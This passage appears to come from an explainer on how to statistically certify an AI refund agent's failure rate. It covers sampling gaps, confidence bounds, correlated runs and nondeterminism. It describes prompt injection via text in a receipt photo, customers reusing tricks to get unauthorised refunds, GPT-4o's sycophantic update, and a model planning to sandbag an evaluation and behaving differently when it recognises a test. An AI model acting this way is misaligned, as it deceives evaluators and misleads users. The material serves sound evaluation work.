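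The shop can legitimately combine the two if it knows how common the tricks are. Suppose the old chats show them in one conversation in 1,000. An agent that falls for them 20% of the time would then make 0.02 unauthorised refunds per 100 conversations, which hardly affects a 1% limit. But this calculation assumes the tricks stay rare. A customer who discovers a sentence that triggers a refund will use it again, and may post it online. Past frequency is a weak guide to hazards of this sort, so the shop would do better to fix the fault than to discount it as rare.

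### Estimating what the sample missed

Neither method directly shows what it has missed, but with a random sample, testers can estimate how often something new will turn up. This estimate is called the Good-Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

Suppose the shop sorts its 200 sampled scenarios by kind of request. "Wrong size" comes up dozens of times, and 12 kinds come up exactly once. If the shop picks one of the 200 at random, the chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 199 is 12 in 200, or 6%, because this is true only of the 12 scenarios whose kind comes up once. The shop drew all its scenarios in the same way, so the one it picked is no different from a new one, and about 6% of future conversations should be of a kind that the sample doesn't contain.

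The algebra gives the same result. Let *pᵢ* be the share of conversations that are of kind *i*, and let *n* be the number of conversations in the sample. The last conversation is of a new kind if it is of some kind *i* and none of the *n* − 1 before it was, which has the probability

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

summed over all kinds. Kind *i* occurs exactly once in the sample with probability *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, because its single appearance could be in any of *n* places. The expected number of kinds seen once is therefore

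Σ *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹

which is *n* times the first sum. So the number of kinds seen once, divided by *n*, estimates the chance of something new. Strictly speaking this is the chance for the 200th conversation, not the 201st, but the difference is negligible.

The 6% is not a failure rate, and the shop shouldn't add it to one. In a random sample, the kinds seen once already represent the kinds not seen at all, so the results on those 12 scenarios are worth checking separately. Suppose all 60 of their runs were valid, and the 12 include the scenario that the agent failed four times out of five but none of the five scenarios it failed once. The agent then failed 4 of 60 runs (6.7%) on the rare kinds and 5 of 900 (0.6%) on the rest. All four failures on the rare kinds come from one scenario, so this is weak evidence, but it would be a good reason to sample more unusual requests before signing.

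The estimate has several limits:

- It applies only to random samples from real or expected use. If the testers wrote the scenarios themselves, the number of kinds seen once reflects their habits.
- It depends on the labels. If the shop treats every conversation as its own kind, all 200 occur once and the estimate is 100%. If it recognises only "refund" and "other", the estimate will probably be zero. The shop should fix the labels before it counts.
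- It is rough. Another sample of 200 could easily contain 8 or 16 kinds seen once. A count of zero wouldn't prove that nothing new is left.
- It gives the frequency of new kinds and no hint of what they are or how much damage they could do.
- It assumes that use stays the same. A new product line or a new fraud can make it obsolete overnight.

### A coverage record for financial agents

A certifier can at least show where test coverage has gaps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard document for each agent a bank deploys. The document states how independently the agent acts, where it operates, what it may and may not do, and which controls contain it. The tests follow from these four statements. The draft sorts actions into 12 classes, from reading data to delegating work to other agents, largely by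 how easily someone can undo them. It classes moving funds as irreversible.

For the scenarios, the draft asks for routine and difficult work within the agent's scope, cases near or beyond its edge, and attempts to make it do something forbidden. It adds a long list of things that go wrong around an agent, including broken tools, conflicting instructions, stale data, instructions hidden in outside documents and human colleagues who are slow to take over. A coverage record then shows which conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards the tests reached, and flags the gaps. Part of the shop's record might look like this:

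| Scenario class | Example for the refund agent | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Unopened item, returned on day 10 | Yes |
| Difficult work within scope | Two items in one order, only one of them faulty | Yes |
| Outside scope | A customer asks about a neighbour's order | Yes |
| Attempt to induce a forbidden action | A customer claims that a manager promised a refund | Yes, in the separate hard-case set |
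| Hidden instructions | A photographed receipt contains text telling the agent to pay | No |
| Tool failure | The payment tool times out after paying | No |
| Delayed handoff | No employee is free to take over | No |

The eight scenarios in which the payment simulator crashed don't count as coverage of tool failures, because the test equipment itself broke and nobody saw how the agent would have handled a broken payment tool in service.

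This table is more useful than a single percentage because a "no" in the row on hidden instructions may matter a great deal to one buyer and not at all to another whose customers can't upload pictures. But the draft calls for a "balanced" set without setting a minimum number of scenarios for each class, so one token scenario could turn a "no" into a "yes". The shop should probably print the number of scenarios and valid runs in the last column instead of "yes" or "no".

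### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even extensive testing can miss a failure that no test was designed to find. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected user reports, including one in which ChatGPT approved of a user's decision to stop taking medication.

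OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update passed the company's pre-launch checks. The standard automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the launch process. The company had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and it decided to launch.

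By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The trial with real users was a better sample of actual use than anything the refund shop can arrange before launch. But it recorded only thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences and usage, and people often like being flattered, so it didn't measure sycophancy even though it covered the right conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already included a requirement that they not be sycophantic. Anyone who had compared that document with the list of evaluations, clause by clause, would have found before launch that no evaluation covered this requirement.

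The combination of changes in the update also seems to have played a part. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and down. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

OpenAI then changed its launch policy, promising to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or based on expert judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

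The refund shop's equivalent of the uneasy expert might be an employee who reads 50 transcripts and finds the agent oddly eager to please. The policy doesn't prohibit eagerness, and the coverage record has no row for it. The shop should add a row and test for it before launch, because an agent that is eager to please customers may eventually give them refunds the policy doesn't allow.

### Models that recognise a test

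All these measures depend on the agent behaving in a test as it would in service. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) argues that testers can no longer take this for granted. It compares the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. A language model can detect a test without being programmed to. In one case the paper cites, Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and answered correctly.

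In their worked example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and finds no sabotaged code. Before testing, the company thought there was a 50% chance that the assistant had harmful aims. A harmful assistant that sabotaged 1% of tasks at random would pass all 1,000 tests less than once in 20,000 times, so the clean result would be very reassuring. But if a harmful assistant can tell tests from real work and behaves well in every test, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the assistant is harmful. The company would still have a 50% chance of deploying a harmful system, and another 10,000 recognisable tests wouldn't change that.

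This can distort a certificate even if the agent has no harmful aims, because the agent may follow rules more carefully when a conversation resembles the tests used in its training. The shop's simulated customers might all write tidy paragraphs, have names like Jane Doe and never make a typing error. Whether a conversation looks like a test is, in effect, one more condition with two values, and the shop may have tried only one of them. Its nine pairwise tests would then cover all 54 pairs only in conversations that look like tests, not in the setting the certificate describes.

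Hsu and colleagues want every test result to include a statement of how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools, data, permissions and response times, because results from an artificial setting may not carry over to a real one. A certifier can also use this statement to identify clues that could let the agent recognise a test. The shop can remove some of them by replaying real conversations, typing errors included, and by giving the simulator the same delays as the real payment system. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in the first live conversations. If the agent refuses late refunds in 99% of tests but in only 90% of similar live requests, the shop should not rely on its test results, however much the tests covered.

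## Deciding how many test runs the claim needs

Even if the shop's scenarios are a fair sample of real conversations, and the agent behaves in them as it would with customers, 960 runs may be too few to support the 1% limit. The shop needs to know how far the true failure rate could be above the observed 0.94%.

### Runs without a failure

The calculation is easiest when a test produces no failures. Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of conversations and the runs are independent. The agent then passes *n* runs in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass 100 runs in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. It would pass 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse agent would do so even less often. A tester who sees 299 clean runs can therefore claim a failure rate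 below 1% at 95% confidence.

In general, the 95% upper confidence bound after *n* runs without a failure is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
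| One in a million | About 3 million |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

Lowering the claimed failure rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires a smaller increase. The 1% claim then needs 459 clean runs instead of 299.

### When some runs fail

If *k* of the *n* runs fail, the bound is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. The tester finds it by solving

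Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* runs fail. With *k* = 0, this is the equation for clean runs again.

The refund agent's 9 failures in 960 runs give an upper bound of about 1.6% on its failure rate, so the tests do not support the 1% claim. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would have 9 or fewer failures in 960 runs about half the time.

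More runs would help only if the agent's failure rate is well below the 1% limit. If the observed rate stayed at 0.94%, the shop would need about 70,000 independent runs to bring the bound below 1%. At 0.5%, 1,200 runs (6 failures) would be enough. The shop would probably do better to improve the agent and test it on new scenarios.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good agents. The next table gives the number of runs needed to support the 1% claim for each number of allowed failures, and how often an agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% would pass.

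| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that a 0.2% agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it began with 299 runs, saw one failure and then extended the test to 473, it would give a bad agent two chances to pass. The 95% confidence level would no longer hold unless the release rule had allowed for the second chance.

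### Five runs of one scenario

All these figures assume independent runs, but the shop's runs are not independent. The agent failed one scenario four times out of five. After two failures, a third was no surprise, and repeating the scenario taught the shop nothing about other requests.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the shop draws *M* scenarios at random and runs each *N* times. Let *ρ* be the agent's chance of failing a given scenario, *τ*² the variance of *ρ* between scenarios, and *q* the average of *ρ*(1 − *ρ*), which measures how erratic the agent is within a scenario. The variance of the overall failure rate is then

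(*τ*² + *q*/*N*) / *M*

More runs per scenario reduce only the second term. More scenarios reduce both.

In a simulated example, Milletarì and Kundu ran 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.025. Grouping them by task gave 0.073, almost three times as much. The ungrouped figure kept shrinking with more runs of the same tasks, although the test still covered only 20 tasks.

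For the refund agent, the ungrouped standard error is 0.31 percentage points. To group the results, the shop calculates a failure rate for each of the 192 scenarios that produced valid runs. The rate is 0% in 186 of them, 20% in five and 80% in one. The spread of these 192 rates gives a standard error of 0.47 points, so the 960 runs give about as much precision as 414 independent ones. As a rough correction, the shop can recalculate the bound for 414 runs at the same failure rate, which raises it from 1.6% to about 2.2%.

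The formula also shows how the shop could have used its runs better:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 5 | 960 | 0.47 |
| 192 | 10 | 1,920 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 5 | 1,920 | 0.34 |
| 960 | 1 | 960 | 0.31 |

These estimates depend heavily on the one scenario with four failures, so another sample could give quite different numbers. Still, doubling the runs of the same 192 scenarios would hardly have reduced the standard error. Running 960 different scenarios once each would have reduced it by a third with the same total number of runs. Even unlimited runs of the original 192 scenarios would have left a standard error of about 0.40.

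In the worst case, the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, so repeated runs add no information. Then 192 scenarios without a failure would support a bound of only 1.5%, however often the shop ran each one. To guard against this, the shop should plan for 299 different scenarios instead of 299 runs.

Repeated runs make sense when writing a realistic scenario takes far more work than running one again, or when the agent is about equally erratic on every request, so that *τ*² is close to zero. They also make sense if the shop wants to know how consistently the agent handles one important request, which pass^k measures. But scenarios can resemble one another too, so if the shop wrote 50 of them from one template about wrong sizes, it should probably treat those 50 as a group, as it does the five runs of one scenario.

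### Rates too low to show by testing

An ordinary test budget is enough to test for a limit of 1%, but not for the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish such rates for either standard or fault-tolerant software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion about testing alone. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

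Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show at 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need twelve and a half years. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that Kalra and Paddock estimated it would take about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. The cars would also have to stay the same throughout, but their makers keep updating them.

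Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models do not remove the need for excessive testing. These models fit a curve to failures that become rarer as engineers fix faults, then extend it to predict later failures. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight of them to 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving cars, which contained 528 occasions when a human took over. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next takeover, which is useful for planning tests. But Zhao and colleagues advise against using the models to decide whether a car is safe, because the latest update could have sharply raised the failure rate, and the curve would not reflect this until the next failure. The same objection applies to an agent whose supplier has just replaced the underlying AI model.

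These arguments concern extreme reliability, and measuring software failure rates can still be worthwhile in other cases. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, so he doubts that standards will require it. Developers who only do what a standard requires may then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is feasible. The refund agent is a good candidate for measurement because its limit is 1% and its failures are easy to count.

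### Adding what the tester already knew

The zero-failure rule doesn't use anything the tester knew before the first run. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which describes how likely the tester considered each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Unlike in the zero-failure rule, "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound, given the prior and the results.

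A full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that testers often choose a curve for mathematical convenience and thereby add assumptions they don't hold. This may do no harm when the data contain plenty of failures, but the choice of curve can decide the result when there are few or none.

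Conservative Bayesian inference requires the tester to specify much less. The tester states a strict target for the failure rate, *g*, and a probability *θ* that the system already meets it. The tester may also state a lowest possible failure rate. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

With no failures, this worst prior is easy to find. If the system meets its target, clean runs are least likely when its failure rate is exactly *g*, so the whole probability *θ* goes there. If it misses the target, the most damaging possibility is a rate just above the claimed limit *p*, because such a system violates the claim but still has the best chance of passing the test. The remaining 1 − *θ* goes there. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is at least

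*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND question, with a target 100 times safer than human drivers. A tester who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets this target needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, more than the RAND figure.

Suppose the shop had set a target of 0.1% for a refund agent that has not yet failed a test. The number of clean runs needed to support the 1% claim would be:

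| Prior confidence that the rate is 0.1% or lower | Failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the problem with relying on a strong prior, since a shop that is 95% sure of its agent at the outset could issue the certificate without running any tests. A supplier selling an agent could also raise *θ* much more easily than arrange another 200 clean runs. The method prevents the tester from adding hidden assumptions to the prior, but it can't make the stated belief true. Zhao and colleagues concede that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars "remains an unsolved problem".

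Their best justification comes from the design. A car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop without using machine learning, so engineers can verify the backup by conventional means. A tester can also look at how many similar systems, built and checked in the same way, turned out to be sound. For the shop, a payment tool that blocks late refunds would be a much better reason for confidence than a good record with last year's model.

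A strong prior can't help the refund agent that the shop tested. If the agent's true failure rate were 0.1%, nine or more failures in 960 independent runs would happen in fewer than one in a million such tests. Anyone who was 90% sure that the agent met this target should now doubt either that belief or the test.

### When a clean record stops helping

Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that another clean run may not increase confidence if the tester doubts that the runs are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure directly follows another. If the second is higher than the first, both failures and successes come in clusters.

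In one of their examples, a tester is 75% sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the tester already has some suspicion that results cluster, confidence rises with the first clean runs and then falls, because a very long clean record could also come from an unreliable system whose tests are all too easy or whose grader overlooks failures. For the same reason, a record with a few failures can justify more confidence than a clean one.

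The decline in confidence comes from worst-case reasoning; the clean runs don't make the system less reliable. The decline disappears if the software may be free of faults. Confidence then levels off below certainty, for example at about 88% if the tester started with a 70% belief in perfection and a 10% suspicion of clustering. This exception might apply to a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but hardly to an agent built on a language model. After 10,000 clean runs, a tester would learn more from using a different source of scenarios or checking the grader than from 10,000 more runs of the same kind.

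The level of detail in the test log can also matter. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. They compare a log that records the type of each failure with one that records only that a failure occurred.

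Both logs support the same claim until a failure occurs, but then they can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the assessor's reasons for trusting the monitor leave open the possibility that it never raises false alarms and only occasionally misses a danger. A false alarm rules out that possibility. In the worst case, all of the assessor's confidence depended on it, and no number of later successes can restore that confidence. An assessor whose log records only "one failure" would wrongly conclude that a finite number of further successes is enough. If the assessor can instead justify a tiny minimum rate for each type of failure, further successes can restore confidence, but in one case this takes about 1,000 times as many as the assessor would calculate from the vaguer log.

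Figures this extreme come from assuming the worst at every step, and the refund shop needn't expect similar ones. It should still record whether each unauthorised refund was late, went to the wrong person or paid a customer twice. If an old log doesn't include these types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the least favourable result.

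### Forecasting the worst requests

A bound on the average failure rate can hide a few requests on which the agent fails often. In a shop with 50,000 conversations a month, somebody will eventually send one of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test how bad the worst request in a much larger number will be. The method has four steps:

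1. Draw test requests at random from the same source as the requests expected in use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Even a request that the model almost always refuses may have a small one.
3. Take the ten highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
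4. Extend the line to the rarer requests that will turn up only in a larger number.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. Suppose the worst of 100 requests to the refund agent gets an unauthorised refund in 0.1% of attempts, and the worst of 1,000 requests does so in 1%. Extending the line through these two points gives a success rate of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 13% for the worst of 100,000.

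Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 requests, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests instead of the ten worst. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

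This is impressive for a forecast across a hundredfold increase in requests, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a certificate, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The method is better suited to warning a developer that an unacceptable request probably exists among the next 50,000. It also depends on only ten points, so another set of test requests could produce a different line. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

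The most doubtful assumption for the refund shop is that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. If customers reuse and share the tricks that work, forecasts based on ordinary conversations will be too low.

Estimating the elicitation probabilities also takes many runs. With five runs of each scenario, the shop can't distinguish a request that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in 100,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least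 one harmful answer to 74% when they took 10,000.

To avoid such large samples, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, drew answers from that version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 200 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/200 of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

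Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. Their estimates cover harmful answers in general, whereas much of the earlier forecasting relied on hand-picked words or sentences. However, they found that innocent rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

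The method also requires access to the model's internals and to the exact probabilities that both versions assign to each answer. A shop that rents its model usually has neither. It would have to ask the supplier for such estimates, or use its own runs to test the requests that would cost it the most money.

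## Handling tests that pass on some runs and fail on others

Six of the shop's 192 scenarios with valid results gave mixed verdicts. The agent failed five of them once in five runs and the sixth four times in five. Rerunning those six and keeping only the new results if the agent passes can erase evidence that the certificate depends on. Software teams often handle mixed results this way, and it can be reasonable for an ordinary program.

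### Unstable tests and unstable agents

A verdict can change between runs because the test apparatus varies or because the agent does. The apparatus is everything the shop built to test the agent, including the simulated customers, the payment simulator and the grader. If the grader reads the payment record before the simulator has updated it, the verdict is not evidence about the agent, and the shop should repair the fault and run the test again. If the agent grants a late refund in one conversation and refuses it in the next, the test has worked, and the shop has to count the failure as a sample of what customers will experience.

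When the simulated customers vary, it is harder to tell whether the agent failed or the test was faulty. It helps to ask whether the same variation would occur in the intended use. If the agent refuses a refund when the customer says "I'd like my money back" but grants one when the customer says "refund me now", the failure counts, because real customers' wording will vary too. If the simulated customer starts answering as though she were the shop assistant, the run is invalid.

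Variation in a rented model belongs to the system, because whatever varies on the supplier's servers will also vary for the shop's customers. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. They fixed the agents' versions and the models' names but did not try to hold the hosted service constant, because no team that rents a model can do so.

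Unclear instructions can also produce mixed results. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for a set of desktop-computer tasks to state what the grader required. GPT-5's chance of solving a task three times in a row rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.2% to 67.3%. Some of this gain may have come from extra help, since the new instructions drew on the grading script. But if a shop's policy sets a 30-day limit without specifying whether it starts at dispatch or at delivery, an agent may well choose differently each time. The shop would have to clarify the policy before it could judge the agent.

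### Finding the cause

Four checks help to locate the source of a mixed result:

1. Repeat the run, perhaps 20 times, without changing anything. One failure in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 66%, so the shop first needs to know whether the failure is rare or common. Repeats show how often the verdict changes but not why.
2. Replay the recorded trace, the full record of messages and tool calls, through the grader several times. The agent does nothing during a replay, so if the verdict changes, the grader is unstable.
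3. Swap the grader. Give the same trace to an employee or to a grader that works differently. If the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the standard is unclear.
4. Run a reference system whose correct verdict the shop already knows. A program that refuses every refund can't make an unauthorised one, so any failure recorded against it comes from the apparatus. A program that grants every refund should fail wherever the policy forbids one, so any pass there means that the grader misses failures.

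If the program that refuses everything runs all 200 scenarios three times without a recorded failure, the zero-failure rule puts the test apparatus's spurious failure rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence, assuming these failures occur independently. However, this program never uses the payment tool and has only short conversations, so it would not reveal faults that appear only when the tool is used or in longer conversations. An employee who follows the policy would be a slower but more realistic reference.

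Replaying traces matters most when the grader is a language model. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that people who use models as judges, or rerun old tests to check for new faults, often wrongly assume that the same input always produces the same output.

Two studies of coding agents show how such checks can rule out the apparatus as the main cause of variation. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they re-ran a finished program from scratch, its score changed by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from the agents' work. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and attributed 60.5% of the variance in its overall score to whether the agent reached a verifiably correct final state. Differences in the judges' scores accounted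 for less of the variance.

The shop should also check some of its passes. If it examines only the nine failures and strikes out those the grader caused, it corrects grading errors that hurt the agent but not those that helped it. Reviewing a random sample of the 951 passes, mixed in with the failures and with the original verdicts hidden, would avoid this bias.

If the payment records and an employee's reading confirm all nine unauthorised refunds, the result remains 9 failures in 960 runs. That total excludes the extra runs from the first check, since the shop chose those scenarios because they had failed.

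### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Setting an agent's temperature to zero does not guarantee that a test gives the same result on every run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. This removes the deliberate randomness, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that commercial services still give varying answers at this setting.

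The variation between runs starts with rounding. If a computer kept only three digits and added 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it would round each sum back to 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and then 101, because 100.8 rounds up. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports the lab's explanation of why the order changes. A server usually processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order for each batch size. The arithmetic for one customer's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, doesn't prevent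 this because the difference doesn't come from a random choice.

Factors other than batching can also change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and still found differences when the server reused stored work from an earlier calculation. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. *Vosti* (2026) argues that identical output requires control over the whole serving system, including how it schedules and stores requests.

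Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows the model. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's method made one model give identical outputs in 1,000 runs but lowered throughput by about 61.5%. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server handling 11 requests slowed from 931 to about 415 tokens a second when just one of them needed repeatable output. A company that rents its model usually can't choose to trade speed for repeatability.

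Small differences matter more in agents because each token influences all the later ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to add a feature to Django, a tool for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

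An agent may be unreliable even when its arithmetic is repeatable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller agents with repeatable arithmetic and a temperature of zero. Two became more reliable and one became less reliable. One of the agents that improved solved 25.9% of tasks on a single run but had an 18.0% chance of solving a task three times in a row. The desktop environment may have varied between runs.

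Repeatable output would make the refund shop's faults easier to reproduce, but no less common. An agent that always wrongly pays out on a certain request will do so for every customer who sends it. Testing at temperature zero is also misleading if the agent runs at another setting in service, because its performance can differ a lot between the two. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

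### What retries hide

Many test pipelines automatically rerun a failed test and continue if it passes the second time. If a scenario fails 30% of the time, a single run catches the fault 30% of the time. If one pass in three attempts is enough, the test reports a failure only when all three attempts fail, which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If all five runs have to pass, it reports a failure 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time.

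| True failure rate of the scenario | Caught by one run | Caught if any pass in three counts | Caught if all five must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 67% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 99.97% |

If the shop's worst scenario really fails 80% of the time, a three-attempt rule would miss it about half the time. The rule would almost never catch any of the five scenarios that failed once, if their true failure rate is 20%.

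Blocking a release after any failure has the opposite drawback, because it can reject a perfect agent. Suppose the test setup produces a spurious failure in 0.5% of runs. With a suite of 200 single runs, the shop would reject a perfect agent 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63% of the time. With 1,000 runs, this rises to 99%.

Retries almost eliminate this problem, because three spurious failures in a row on one scenario would happen about once in 8 million attempts. But a retry rule based only on verdicts treats the agent's failures the same way as the simulator's. A retry is safe when other evidence, such as a crash log, shows that the apparatus failed, and the shop should keep the original record. Repairing the apparatus is better still, because reducing its fault rate from 0.5% to 0.01% would bring the 63% down to 2%.

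Customers can retry too. If the agent grants a particular late refund in 20% of attempts, a customer who opens five separate chats has a 67% chance of getting it at least once.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k and pass^k can lead to very different reports from the same runs. If a scenario has *n* runs, of which *c* passed, the estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

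pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

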